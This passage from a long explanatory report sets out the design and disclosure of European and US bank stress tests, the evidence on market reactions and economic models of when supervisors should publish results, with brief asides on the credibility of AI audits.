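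The most controversial part of both tests was their treatment of government bonds, when investors feared that Greece and other countries would default. A bank's "trading book" contains the bonds it intends to trade, which it values at market prices. Its "banking book" contains bonds it plans to keep, and a fall in their price usually doesn't count as a loss unless the bank expects a default. The 2010 test reduced the value of government bonds in the trading book only. In 2011 the EBA also required banks to set aside more money against government bonds in the banking book, according to its summary report (reposted by beSpacific). The explicit price cuts still applied only to the trading book.

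Suppose a bank holds €10 billion of Greek bonds, including €1 billion in its trading book. The test applies a 20 percent price cut only to the trading book, so the bank loses €0.2 billion. If it had to sell all the bonds at that price, it would lose €2 billion.

### Banks that passed and then needed rescue

Both Irish banks in the 2010 test passed. Allied Irish Banks ended the worst scenario with a tier 1 ratio of 6.5 percent and cleared the threshold by about €600 million. Within a year, it needed a bailout and Ireland was under an international rescue program. Dexia, a Belgian bank, looked much safer in 2010, with a ratio of 10.9 percent after the worst scenario. It passed again in July 2011, but governments had bailed it out by July 2012. Bankia in Spain and SNS in the Netherlands also passed in 2011 and later needed bailouts, as FIRSTonline reported.

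These rescues don't prove that anyone miscalculated, because a pass meant only that a bank would have enough capital left after one particular recession. A bank that passed could still fail if lenders stopped funding it or events turned out worse than the scenario. But the supervisors had published the results to restore confidence, so investors could reasonably read a pass as an assurance that the bank was sound.

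A mistaken pass also makes other banks' passes less valuable. Let w be the share of banks that investors think are weak, and q the chance that a weak bank passes. If sound banks always pass, the probability that a bank with a pass is weak is

wq / (wq + 1 − w)

Suppose 20 percent of banks are weak (w) and 40 percent of weak banks pass the test (q). A pass then lowers the probability that a bank is weak from 20 percent to 9 percent. If a few rescues persuade investors that q is 70 percent, a pass lowers it only to 15 percent. Sound banks will then pay more to borrow because the tester passed other banks that were weak. A wrong CAMELS rating does much less of this damage because few outsiders see it.

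A bank that wrongly passes a stress test is easier to identify than one that wrongly fails. If a sound bank fails and raises capital it didn't need, it survives, and nobody can tell whether it would have survived anyway. Supervisors who care about their reputation therefore have a reason to be strict. But European supervisors also had a reason to be lenient. They had to leave follow-up to national authorities, some of whose governments were short of money, and revealing a large capital shortfall that nobody could fund might have made the panic worse.

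Many investors had noticed the leniency beforehand. Ellahie quotes JP Morgan analysts who called the 2011 assumptions "relatively mild for a recession scenario". Later, in its reply to the EU's auditors, which FIRSTonline quoted, the EBA blamed Europe's lack of integrated supervision and a common financial safety net rather than its own work. Those gaps explain why the EBA couldn't fix the banks, but not why so few failed the test.

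An AI auditor who publishes only a verdict takes a similar risk. If a model passes and later causes serious harm, the public may stop trusting the auditor's other passes, even if the harm was outside the audit's scope.

### Exposures that outsiders could test themselves

In 2010 the supervisors encouraged banks to publish their government debt holdings by country, and most did. In 2011 the EBA published the figures itself in a standard format. For each bank, it showed government debt holdings by country, maturity and accounting category, along with lending to companies, households and other banks. Ellahie counts about 3,200 data points, compared with 142 in 2010.

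Bischof and Daske (2012), in *Mandatory supervisory disclosure, voluntary disclosure, and risk-taking of financial institutions*, describe the release as largely a response to critics who thought the earlier tests too easy. Anyone who doubted the scenario could now apply a harsher one. Suppose the EBA projects that a bank will have €9 billion of capital left against €140 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 6.4 percent, and the bank passes. An analyst sees that it holds €5 billion of Greek bonds in its banking book and assumes they will lose half their value. If the test counted no loss on those bonds, the bank's capital falls to €6.5 billion and its ratio to 4.6 percent, and it fails.

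This reduces the harm from a lenient test, because investors no longer have to accept the supervisor's assumptions. It doesn't help if the bank's figures are wrong, since the analyst and the EBA both start from them. It can also expose a bank to a run if the analyst's scenario is absurdly harsh but widely believed.

Ding, Guembel and Ozanne (2024), in *Market Information in Banking Supervision*, argue that speculators have an incentive to find bad banks that wrongly passed. In their model, markets help to correct wrong passes but not wrong fails, so the best test is a lenient one. Speculators need information to find these banks, and they had much less of it in 2010 than in 2011.

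Researchers still use the published data. *Network Contagion Dynamics in European Banking* (2025) draws on files from the 2018, 2021 and 2023 tests to model how trouble might spread between banks. The EBA changed its item codes and file layouts between tests, so comparing the same measure across years takes some work.

### What investors learned in 2011

Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as information producers*, asked whether investors learned anything new from the 2011 results. They ran an event study on 96 banks, including some the EBA had not tested. Share prices reacted significantly to the results, which investors had not been able to anticipate. In the 2009 US test, by contrast, investors had largely worked out beforehand which companies were short of capital.

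Petrella and Resti also tested two hypotheses about which information investors valued. The "zoom" hypothesis was that they valued the detailed historical data on each bank, and the "stress" hypothesis was that they valued the simulated results. Bianchi explains in *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work* that if only the historical data had mattered, supervisors could have published it and discussed the simulations with banks in private. Petrella and Resti found support for both hypotheses.

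Tested banks' shares gained on average over the first three days, but this average is a poor guide to the typical bank because the gain was entirely due to the Irish banks. Investors may have thought those banks were recovering under their rescue program.

Ellahie compared tested banks with similar untested companies around nine announcements in 2010 and 2011. He started with 81 tested banks and found matches for up to 72 of them. He measured two things:

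- information asymmetry, meaning that some investors know more than others, which he inferred from the gap between buying and selling prices (the bid-ask spread) on shares and bonds
- uncertainty about what a bank is worth, which he inferred from the prices of share options and credit default swaps

The 2010 results had no significant effect on information asymmetry. In the month after the 2011 results, bid-ask spreads fell by 11 percent on tested banks' short-term bonds and 14 percent on their long-term bonds, relative to companies outside banking. But uncertainty rose, and Ellahie could not tell whether investors distrusted the published figures or were reacting to the worsening debt crisis.

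Ellahie then used the published exposures to calculate each bank's government debt risk, by multiplying its holdings of each country's debt by the cost of insuring that debt and adding the results. Over the next three months, a bank at the 75th percentile of this measure had a share return 9.7 percentage points lower than one at the 25th, and its own default insurance became about 0.37 percentage points more expensive. He takes this as evidence that the exposures were informative.

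The government debt figures were useful for predicting which banks would suffer. But a bank with large holdings of Italian and Greek bonds would have lost value as the crisis deepened even if the EBA had published nothing. The relationship between these holdings and share returns was much weaker over one month than over three, which could mean either that investors learned slowly or that bad news about governments came later. Petrella and Resti found that holdings of government debt did not significantly explain the immediate share price reaction once they took other published measures into account. So the evidence that investors learned from the results as a whole is stronger than the evidence that they learned from the government debt figures in particular.

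### How banks changed their reporting and their bond holdings

Bischof and Daske studied what banks disclosed after supervisors published the tested banks' exposures. Their 2012 draft covers 82 tested banks, 104 untested banks and 87 insurers. They read 2,012 sets of company disclosures to see which institutions voluntarily reported the same details about their exposures to Portugal, Ireland, Italy, Greece and Spain. The table shows the share that did so in the reporting periods just before and just after each release.

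| Detail, and the test that first required or requested it | Tested banks, before | Tested banks, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government debt by country (2010) | 9.9% | 26.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Accounting category of that debt (2011) | 21.3% | 69.9% | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Maturity of that debt (2011) | 4.0% | 38.4% | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| Other lending by country (2011) | 14.7% | 28.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

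Investors were demanding more information from everyone during the crisis, which probably explains some of the increase. But disclosure of each detail increased most at the tested banks, just after supervisors published that detail. Once a bank has collected the figures and the public has seen them, it is easier to publish the next set.

The published version of *Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Disclosure, and Stock Market Liquidity* (Bischof and Daske, 2013) reports that tested banks' shares generally became harder to trade after the 2011 results, as bid-ask spreads widened. The widening was entirely due to banks that did not commit to continuing the disclosures themselves. One interpretation is that investors value a promise of regular information more than a single release. However, the draft found that banks with good news tended to disclose sooner, so the banks that made no commitment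 may have had wider spreads because they were in worse condition.

Banks also reduced their risks. Between December 2010 and September 2011, the average tested bank cut its exposure to the five governments by an amount equal to 28 percent of its tier 1 capital, and the median bank by 13 percent. The banks with the worst test results cut theirs significantly more. Bischof and Daske could not distinguish the effect of investor pressure from that of pressure by supervisors, who would have known the results even if they had stayed secret. The European Central Bank (ECB) was also buying government bonds in August 2011, which gave all banks a chance to sell, though the weakest had the most reason to. If many banks sell a troubled government's bonds at once, that government may find it harder to borrow, so the financial system may not become safer even if individual banks do.

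In December 2011 the EBA tried a blunter method that dropped the hypothetical recession. It deducted a buffer for government debt from each bank's actual capital and required any bank whose remaining capital ratio was below 9 percent to raise more.

### Checking the assets before the test

The European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014) reviewed the EBA's early work. According to the auditors' press release, carried by Mondo Visione, the tests had helped to get many banks recapitalized but had also shown the limits of testing banks without assessing the quality of their assets. Every stress test starts from a bank's current capital, and a bank that overvalues its loans overstates that capital. Gunther and Moore found that US banks do this often enough for examiners to make a difference.

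In 2014 the ECB therefore combined the stress test with a review of asset quality. Suppose a bank reports €8 billion of capital against €80 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10 percent, and reviewers find that its loans are worth €1.6 billion less than it claimed. Its starting ratio falls to 8 percent. If the simulated recession lowers its ratio by 4 percentage points, the bank ends at 4 percent instead of 6 and fails a 5 percent threshold that it would otherwise have passed. In that year's EU-wide test, 24 of the 123 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of more than €24 billion. About a fifth of the banks failed, compared with 8 or 9 percent in the earlier tests. The asset review probably contributed to the increase, but the scenario and the threshold had changed too.

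The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test left out some risky banks and that its scenario was not severe enough in some countries. The EBA also relied entirely on national supervisors and the ECB to check the banks' estimates, as EUbusiness reported. Although the volume of published data was unprecedented, it did not show each bank's capital requirement or how many banks would have breached theirs. Readers therefore could not tell whether a projected capital ratio of 9 percent was above or below what a bank needed.

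The ECB now publishes bank-specific capital requirements. In November the ECB (2026) said it was keeping them broadly stable for 2027. The requirements depend partly on supervisors' confidential assessment of each bank, so depositors get a rough idea of the supervisor's opinion without seeing the reasons. In the US, the OCC keeps secret the minimum capital ratios it sets for individual banks. Banks under the ECB have operated with their requirements published in ordinary times. This suggests that publishing a summary of a supervisor's judgment need not cause runs, though it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

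Some weaknesses can't be expressed as a capital ratio. In 2026 the ECB tested how 110 banks would cope with geopolitical shocks. Karaca (2026) reported in *ECB'den Avrupa bankalarına kritik uyarı* that the banks could construct scenarios involving war, cyberattacks and broken supply chains, but had significant gaps in risk management and crisis planning.

### Comparing Europe with the United States

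The 2010 European test projected losses similar in size to those in the 2009 US test, spread over many more banks. But it found only 7 of 91 banks short of capital, compared with 10 of 19 in the US. The measure of capital explains some of the difference. The US shortfalls were mostly in common equity, whereas the 2010 European test assessed only tier 1 capital, so it could not have detected shortfalls of that kind.

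*Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* compares US and European tests from 2009 to 2019. It measures a bank's opacity by how much credit rating agencies disagree about the bank. Disagreement fell after US supervisors published their results. This suggests the results gave the agencies useful information, although the agencies would also agree more if they all copied the supervisor's view.

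In Europe, the effects of publishing stress test results seem to depend on the bank. The ECB (2022) found that prices moved more when the results concerned vulnerable banks. Georgoutsos and Moratis (2019), in *On the informative value of the EU-wide stress tests*, concluded that the 2018 test was more informative than the 2016 one, but only for banks in heavily indebted countries and in countries outside the euro area. Investors presumably had less to learn about banks they already thought were safe.

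Researchers have very few cases for studying what happens to a bank that fails a stress test. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, by Ahnert and colleagues, pooled US and European tests and had 361 passes and 31 fails among its share price observations. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of the average is about 0.3 points for the passes and 0.9 for the fails. The two averages would have to differ by about 1.8 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

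Even that is optimistic, because the fails are not independent. Five of the seven banks that failed in 2010 were Spanish, as were five of the eight in 2011. If the 31 fails carry only as much information as eight independent ones, the difference would have to be about 3.5 points. Many of the Spanish banks were savings banks without listed shares, so share price studies leave out some of the weakest banks.

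A sample of this size can reveal a large average fall in the share prices of banks that failed the test, but it is too small to show how often a published fail starts a run. If none of 31 independent fails had led to a run, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. Supervisors chose the scenarios and thresholds, and banks often raised capital before the results came out. The banks that failed may therefore have been ones that supervisors thought could survive the publicity, or ones whose problems investors already knew about.

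## Economic models of when to publish results

Few banks have failed a published stress test, so economists rely heavily on mathematical models to work out when publication helps. The main models suggest that supervisors should publish more in a crisis than in calm times, and more when the government can afford to rescue banks. One model also implies that a supervisor can sometimes save the most banks by deliberately passing weak ones.

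### Four costs of publishing

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) reviews the theory and identifies four drawbacks of publishing results for individual banks.

Publishing results may lead banks to stop sharing risk. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will lose $10 million, but not which. Each can pay $1 million into a common fund that covers the loss. If the supervisor first reveals which bank will lose the money, the other nine have no reason to pay. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Real banks share risk by lending to one another and by trading derivatives.

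Publication can also distort what banks do, because managers may choose loans that look good in the test over loans that earn more. Goldstein and Sapra (2012), in an earlier draft, illustrate this by modeling a bank that chooses between two loan portfolios. Suppose the long-term loans are worth $100 million in total and earn $10 million in the first year, while the short-term loans are worth $90 million in total but earn $30 million that year. Investors see the earnings but not which loans the bank chose. Managers pick the better loans if the bank reports only at the end, but if it reports every year and some shareholders plan to sell early, they may pick the worse loans to raise the early share price. Goldstein and Sapra cite a laboratory experiment by Bhojraj and Libby, in which experienced financial managers became more short-sighted when they faced frequent reporting and intense pressure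 from share prices.

The third cost is an excessive market reaction. A bank's lenders care about its condition, but also about what other lenders will do, and a published result tells them something about both. In a model by Morris and Shin, the weight that a lender puts on its own private information is

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + a]

Here a is the precision of the published result, b is the precision of the private information, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much the lender wants to act as other lenders do. If both sources are equally precise, each should get a weight of one half, but a lender with r at 0.8 gives the private information only one sixth. An imprecise result can therefore do harm even if unbiased, especially at a bank with short-term debts, assets that are hard to sell and many small creditors.

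Some evidence for this comes from Argentina, where the public credit registry announced in 1998 that it would start showing lenders' assessments of 540,000 small borrowers. Lenders that already had bad news about a borrower learned nothing from the announcement, yet they cut the borrower's credit, presumably because they expected other lenders to cut it too. Laboratory evidence is mixed. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Cox, Davis and colleagues, 2023) cites one experiment in which people reacted too weakly to public information to distort prices, and another in which traders often overreacted to it.

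Finally, publication can discourage private research that helps supervisors. Traders research banks because they can profit from knowing more than others, and their trades move share and bond prices, which supervisors use to learn about the banks. If a supervisor publishes what traders would have found out, traders have less reason to do the research. But publication also makes trading less risky, which encourages traders to act on whatever else they know. Supervisors can avoid most of the problem by publishing what traders can't discover for themselves.

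Goldstein and Sapra still conclude that publishing stress test results is beneficial overall, because it promotes financial stability. They add that it makes supervisors more accountable for how they run the tests and treat the banks that fail. They don't quantify the benefits or drawbacks, so this is a judgment. To reduce the drawbacks, they suggest publishing each bank's detailed exposures with its result, so that investors can see whether it rearranged its assets to pass. They also suggest announcing the remedy with any bad news. They would keep the test models secret, according to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests how much do we need to know*.

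The 2012 draft repeatedly suggests publishing only aggregate results as another remedy. That would reduce all three drawbacks it discusses, but investors would learn nothing about individual banks. Europe published only aggregate results in 2009, and the World Economic Forum's *What can we learn from the success of US bank stress tests?* (2015) says investors widely disbelieved them.

### Why a supervisor might pass weak banks

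*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models the trade-off between preserving risk sharing and reassuring investors. In a simplified version, a strong bank is worth an estimated 1.2 and a weak one 0.6, and a bank collapses if it ends up with less than 1. A strong bank with bad luck could still end up below 1, but a bank can remove that risk by selling its assets to investors now for at least 1. Investors pay the average value of all the banks that look the same to them, so they fund a group only if its average is at least 1.

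The table shows how many banks the supervisor can make safe under each policy. The other banks survive only if they are lucky.

| Strong banks | Average value | Say nothing | Reveal every bank | Pass all the strong and some weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.02 | 100% safe | 70% safe | 100% safe |
| 60% | 0.96 | None safe | 60% safe | 90% safe |
| 40% | 0.84 | None safe | 40% safe | 60% safe |

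If the supervisor publishes nothing, investors fund every bank when 70 percent are strong, so naming the weak ones would only do harm. If only 60 percent are strong, investors fund none, because the average bank is worth less than the required 1. Each strong bank is worth 0.2 more than that threshold and each weak bank 0.4 less, so two strong banks can offset one weak one. Out of 100 banks, the supervisor can therefore pass the 60 strong ones and 30 of the 40 weak ones. Those 90 banks have an average value of exactly 1, and investors fund them all.

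Publishing only the aggregate result would not help here. Investors would learn that the average is 0.96 and fund nobody.

The example so far assumes that banks don't know their own value. If they do, a strong bank may refuse to sell for as little as 1. Suppose reaching 1 is worth an extra 0.5 to the bank, and a strong bank has a one in five chance of falling short. It will then accept no less than 1.2 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 1.1. The average of the group must now reach 1.1, so it takes five strong banks to support a weak one. With 70 percent strong, saying nothing no longer works because the average is only 1.02, and the supervisor can make at most 84 percent of banks safe. In general, Goldstein and Leitner find that the supervisor should disclose more when banks have private knowledge of their value. In some versions of their model, it has to reveal every bank's value.

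A strong bank would also prefer to prove its strength and sell for 1.2, which would leave the weak banks without support. The supervisor would have to stop the strong bank from proving its strength, much as US rules stop banks from advertising good CAMELS ratings.

In the economic model, an undeserved pass can help make a weak bank safe by attracting investors' money. Most AI audits don't have this effect, because a dangerous AI model stays dangerous after it passes, so an auditor has no comparable reason to pass it.

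### Why a government that can rescue banks can reveal more

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) added bank runs and government money. In its model, withholding results does harm even if nobody runs, because investors who can't tell strong banks from weak ones charge both a high interest rate. Strong banks then decline to borrow and miss profitable investments, just as owners of good used cars keep them off a market full of "lemons". But if the supervisor reveals the weak banks, their depositors may run.

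Consider 120 banks, half of them strong. Suppose depositors run if they think the chance that their bank is strong is below 30 percent, and strong banks borrow only if investors put that chance at 60 percent or more. The supervisor could choose among three policies:

| Policy | Strong banks that miss investments | Weak banks that suffer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 60 | 0 |
| Limited disclosure: 80 banks get a good grade (48 strong) and 40 a bad one (12 strong) | 12 | 0 |
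| Maximal disclosure: 100 banks get a good grade (60 strong) and 20 a bad one (none strong) | 0 | 20 |

Limited disclosure prevents runs by putting some strong banks in the bad group, so that a bad grade doesn't prove that a bank is weak. Maximal disclosure lets every strong bank invest, but it exposes 20 weak banks to runs. If the government can guarantee the deposits of those 20 banks, it can choose maximal disclosure without causing runs.

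Guarantees cost the government money when weak banks' investments fail. The model assumes that the harm from the taxes that pay for them rises with the square of the amount, so guaranteeing 20 banks does four times as much harm as guaranteeing ten. A government with strong finances can accept this harm and reveal the weak banks, while one with weak finances may have to limit what it discloses.

This leads to what Faria-e-Castro and colleagues call the paradox of fiscal capacity. A government that can't afford large runs may keep its banks opaque and subsidize lending instead. In their simulations with a cautious government, this policy can cost more on average than revealing the weak banks and guaranteeing deposits when necessary. The government chooses it anyway because its worst case costs less.

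Goldstein and Leitner illustrate another way to use public money. A strong bank is worth 1.2, a weak one 0.4, and the government has 0.4 to spend. If it gives everything to the weak bank, investors identify that bank and value it at 0.8, too little for it to raise what it needs. If it gives 0.2 to each without revealing which is weak, the average is exactly 1, and both can raise what they need. In October 2008, the US Treasury gave capital to nine major institutions of differing strength. Ben Bernanke later said that officials chose a general group to avoid stigmatizing any one bank.

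### Publishing in a crisis and staying silent in calm years

Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2015), in *Transparency in the Financial System*, also conclude that the best policy depends on the condition of the banks. In calm times investors will lend to the average bank, so naming the weak ones only exposes them to runs. In a crisis investors won't lend to the average bank, so the supervisor has to identify the stronger banks to save them.

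But if supervisors publish only in a crisis, publication is bad news. The earlier example, with banks worth 1.2 and 0.6, can be extended so that 70 percent of banks are strong in a good year and 60 percent in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally common, only the supervisor knows which kind of year it is, and it can reveal every bank's value or none. Its best rule is to reveal nothing in good years, which protects all banks, and everything in bad years, which protects the 60 percent of banks that are strong.

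In a bad year, though, the supervisor will be tempted to stay silent, because investors would then assume the year is good and fund every bank. If investors expect this, they will respond to silence by valuing the average bank at 0.99 and funding none. The supervisor then has to reveal every bank's results even in good years, and protects only 70 percent of banks. In the full model, a supervisor that can't commit to its rule stays silent too often, which makes a run on the whole system more likely.

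A supervisor could avoid this by fixing the publication dates in advance, so that people couldn't infer the state of the economy from the fact that it published. It would then have to publish in calm years too, which is a disadvantage in the model.

### Keeping the supervisor to its rule

The plan to pass 30 of the 40 weak banks has a similar problem. Once investors trust the passes, the supervisor could save the other ten weak banks by passing them too. If investors expect this, they value a pass at 0.96 and the plan fails.

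Checking that ten banks had failed wouldn't tell investors whether the supervisor had failed the right ones. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender whose audience sees how many good and bad results it gives out, but not the rule behind them. The sender can secretly switch to another rule that produces the same totals. Our supervisor, for example, might fail a strong bank and pass a weak one in its place, because the weak bank needs investors' money more. The paper finds that such a sender can't credibly persuade anyone in markets with adverse selection, where sellers know more about quality than buyers do.

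Publishing the banks' detailed exposures would let investors check the average, but it would also help them pick out the weak banks. Ding and colleagues welcomed speculators who find bad banks that wrongly passed, but in Goldstein and Leitner's model those speculators would undo the rescue. An outside examiner could instead certify the group's average without naming the weak banks. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues note that hiring outside consultants is a way to commit to not altering the results.

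Supervisors could also run extra tests and hide the bad results. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), this makes the sender of the results, here the supervisor, less credible only if the audience is unsure of the sender's capacity to run tests. An AI developer that publishes a favorable audit has the same problem if it may have commissioned several audits privately. Registering each audit before it begins would help.

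Parlasca (2021), in *Time Inconsistency in Stress Test Design*, finds that central banks want to look tough before a test, so that banks behave prudently, and to be soft afterwards, so that markets stay calm. Parlasca proposes that a higher authority set the framework for announcing results. In many settings, the best framework is a common threshold that every bank either passes or fails. *Rollover risk and stress test credibility* concludes that supervisors with little credibility can't stop a general run by publishing falsely reassuring aggregate results, and have to report on individual banks even though this causes some runs.

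Investors also have to understand the rule. Cox and colleagues tested a version of Goldstein and Leitner's model in a laboratory, where each "bank" owned an asset with a basic value of $6, $9 or $13, plus or minus a random amount of up to $5. The bank earned a $15 bonus if it sold the asset for more than $10, or if it kept the asset and the final value exceeded $10. The average basic value is about $9.33, so buyers who know nothing more should bid less than $10. If they know only that an asset is one of the two better types, the average is $11 and they should bid more than $10.

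Human buyers persistently bid too much, particularly after a round with a high random amount, which undermined the effect of changing the disclosure rule. When computers bid exactly the expected value, partial disclosure increased risk sharing largely as the theory predicts, even though the people playing the banks often made poor decisions. Cox and colleagues reasonably think overbidding is unlikely to worry regulators who fear bank failures. But the computers were programmed to interpret the rule perfectly, so the experiment gives little reason to think that frightened investors would interpret it correctly.

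Passing weak banks could also ruin later tests. If the supervisor passes 30 of the 40 weak banks, a third of all passes go to weak banks, and some of these could still get into trouble later. If investors then suspected that slightly more than 30 weak banks had passed, they would stop funding the whole group, because its average was exactly 1. A more cautious supervisor could pass only 20 weak banks. This protects 80 percent of banks instead of 90, but raises the average to 1.05, so investors would still fund the group if they suspected that slightly more than 20 had passed. *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, by Zeng and Shapiro, models two tests in a row, in which the first shapes the bank's beliefs about how strict the second will be. In this model, a supervisor may even want a reputation for leniency, since a bank that fears having to raise capital might lend too little.

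### Comparing the models with the evidence

The predicted link between rescue money and disclosure is probably the easiest to check. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues point out that the US had a backstop in 2009 and ran a demanding test, while Europe had no common backstop in 2010 and ran a weak one. By 2014, Europe had a common rescue fund and a central bank program to buy government bonds, and its review that year was much more rigorous. Ireland also fits the prediction. A 2011 test, conducted largely by outside advisers after Ireland entered its international rescue program, found that Irish banks needed €24 billion.

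Europe's 2011 test fits less well, because the European Banking Authority published far more data about each bank than supervisors had in 2010, even though governments' finances had worsened. Bouvard and colleagues' model can explain this, because it predicts more disclosure as a crisis deepens. When a crisis also damages public finances, the two models make opposite predictions. Researchers could compare them by relating how much each country published to its government's borrowing costs and its banks' losses, but they would need more than a few tests.

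Supervisors in both the US and Europe now publish results in ordinary years, although Bouvard and colleagues advise staying silent in calm times. Researchers can therefore look for the four costs in the yearly results.

It is harder to tell whether supervisors deliberately pass weak banks. Allied Irish Banks and Dexia both passed and then needed rescue, which fits the theory, but an honest mistake or a lenient scenario could have produced the same result. A high pass rate isn't proof either, since supervisors might reveal just enough about a test for banks to choose sensible risks and pass, as *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) suggests. If a supervisor announced its rule in advance, researchers could compare the share of passing banks that later needed help with the share the rule implied. They could learn even more from supervisors' internal estimates, but those are confidential.

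## Yearly US stress test results since 2011

As US banks recovered from the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published more and more about each of them.

### From no names to published objections

There was no supervisory stress test in 2010. In 2011 the Federal Reserve began a yearly review of large banks' capital plans, which set out the dividends and share repurchases that each bank wants to make. The review combined a stress test with an assessment of how well the bank planned its capital. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, describe how publication grew, and Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) add details in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*

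| Year | Banks tested | What the Federal Reserve published about each bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 19 | Nothing, though it published the scenario |
| 2012 | 19 | Projected losses by type of loan, and capital ratios |
| 2013 | 18 | The same, plus any objection to the bank's capital plan, with a short reason |
| 2014 | 30 | The same, for two recession scenarios instead of one |

In 2011 the Federal Reserve did not name the banks whose capital plans it had objected to, but some of those banks disclosed the objections themselves. From 2013 banks also had to publish their own loss estimates for the Federal Reserve's scenario, so readers could compare them with the Federal Reserve's estimates.

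The Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan because the bank's projected capital fell below a minimum or because its planning was poor. An objection to poor planning is a supervisor's opinion of the bank's managers, and Larkmoor would break the rules if it revealed such an opinion about itself. The Federal Reserve published the opinion with a short reason, but kept the capital plan and the detailed assessment behind the objection confidential.

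### How a result became a capital requirement

A bank that received an objection could make only the payouts the Federal Reserve approved. From 2014, a bank whose first result was too low could reduce its planned payouts once before the final decision. The Federal Reserve published the bank's capital ratios under both plans, so investors could see that it had originally planned to pay out too much.

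In March 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced this pass-or-fail system with a "stress capital buffer", an amount of capital that a bank must hold above the minimum. *The Adaptability of Stress Testing* (Quarles, 2020), by the Federal Reserve's then vice chair for supervision, explains that the test results determine the size of each bank's buffer. Suppose two banks start with capital ratios of 12 percent, and in the test one falls to 10 percent and the other to 8. If the minimum is 4.5 percent, both would have passed under the old system, but now the bank that fell to 8 percent has to hold more capital than the other in ordinary times.

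The Federal Reserve publishes each large bank's total capital requirement, which includes a buffer based partly on its stress test results. The buffer would have been hard to keep secret in any case. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, noted that securities law might require some banks to disclose their buffers before the Federal Reserve did. In 2020 he asked them to wait until markets closed on June 29, two trading days after the results came out, so that every bank had time to understand its own results.

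### What investors learned on nine dates

Earlier event studies of the US tests had found significant average returns on some dates but not others. Flannery and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thought averages were the wrong measure. Good and bad news can cancel out in an average, especially when investors know the publication date in advance and react only to surprises.

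They therefore measured the size of each bank's abnormal return over three days and ignored its direction. Because this measure is always positive, they compared it with its usual level over 120 trading days rather than with zero. An asterisk in the table marks a size that differs from the usual one at the 5 percent significance level.

| Results published | Average return | Average size of move | Usual size |
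|---|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2009 | +3.3% | 9.4%* | 2.7% |
| March 18, 2011 | −2.2% | 2.4%* | 1.6% |
| March 13, 2012 | +4.3% | 4.3%* | 1.8% |
| March 7, 2013 | +0.8% | 1.7%* | 1.2% |
| March 14, 2013 | −0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| March 20, 2014 | −0.4% | 1.9%* | 1.0% |
| March 26, 2014 | −0.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| March 5, 2015 | +2.0% | 2.1%* | 1.1% |
| March 11, 2015 | +1.6% | 1.8%* | 1.1% |

(From 2013 there were two dates a year because the Federal Reserve released the stress test results about a week before its decisions on capital plans. The usual size for 2009 comes from the months after the test. Before it, shares were so volatile that the usual move was 6.5 percent.)

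After the results of March 20, 2014, gains at some banks almost canceled losses at others, so the average return was close to zero even though the typical move was nearly twice its usual size. In March 2012 the average return equaled the average size of the moves, so practically all the tested banks beat the market.

Leaving out 2009, tested banks moved by an average of 2.0 percent instead of the usual 1.3. For a bank worth $50 billion, that is about $1 billion instead of $650 million. Untested large banks also moved slightly more than usual, by 1.7 percent instead of 1.5, so some of the news was about banking in general, and some may have been unrelated to the tests. The gap of about 0.4 percentage points between the two groups is a more cautious estimate of what investors learned about the tested banks in particular.

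Trading in tested banks' shares also rose on all nine dates, and the rise was significant on seven. Both reactions were stronger at riskier banks, where an outsider would most want new information. Shares moved about half a percentage point more at banks whose market value relative to assets was one standard deviation lower. They also moved more at banks that had lost more in the financial crisis.

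Credit default swap spreads moved much more than usual in 2009, but on the later dates they changed by an average of 3.1 percent, the same as on ordinary days. Flannery and colleagues suggest that investors thought a severe recession too unlikely to affect the risk of default. So the yearly results were news to shareholders but apparently not to lenders, the people who could start a run. That is reassuring about publication in calm years, but it is little evidence of how lenders would react to bad results in a crisis.

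### Looking for the costs of publication

Flannery and colleagues also looked for three of the harms that Goldstein and Sapra had predicted: less private research, distorted lending and less risk-sharing among banks.

Published results do not appear to have discouraged private research by stock analysts. The banks in the original 2009 group gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did, and the analysts' earnings forecasts were no less accurate than before.

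Flannery and colleagues looked for distorted lending using the two sets of loss estimates that became public in 2013, the Federal Reserve's and the banks' own. If the Federal Reserve expects a bank to lose 8 percent on its credit cards and the bank expects only 5 percent, the bank has a reason to lend less on cards and more on loans for which the Federal Reserve estimates losses more leniently. They found no consistent sign of this in the three quarters after each test. Among loan types that made up at least 3 percent of a bank's lending, the only significant result was the opposite of the expected distortion. Commercial property lending grew faster where the Federal Reserve was more pessimistic than the bank.

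Short-term borrowing between banks fell after 2009, but less at banks that had been tested from the start. Banks with bad results did not borrow significantly less afterwards or pay more to borrow. This is weak evidence, because banks held so much spare cash in those years that few needed to borrow from one another.

The study reports two limits. Conditions were fairly good for banks after 2009 and few of them failed the tests, so the costs might appear in a worse period. The data also include only the totals for each type of loan, so a bank that kept its credit card lending constant but moved to riskier customers, in a way the Federal Reserve's models didn't detect, would look unchanged.

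### Results that investors could predict

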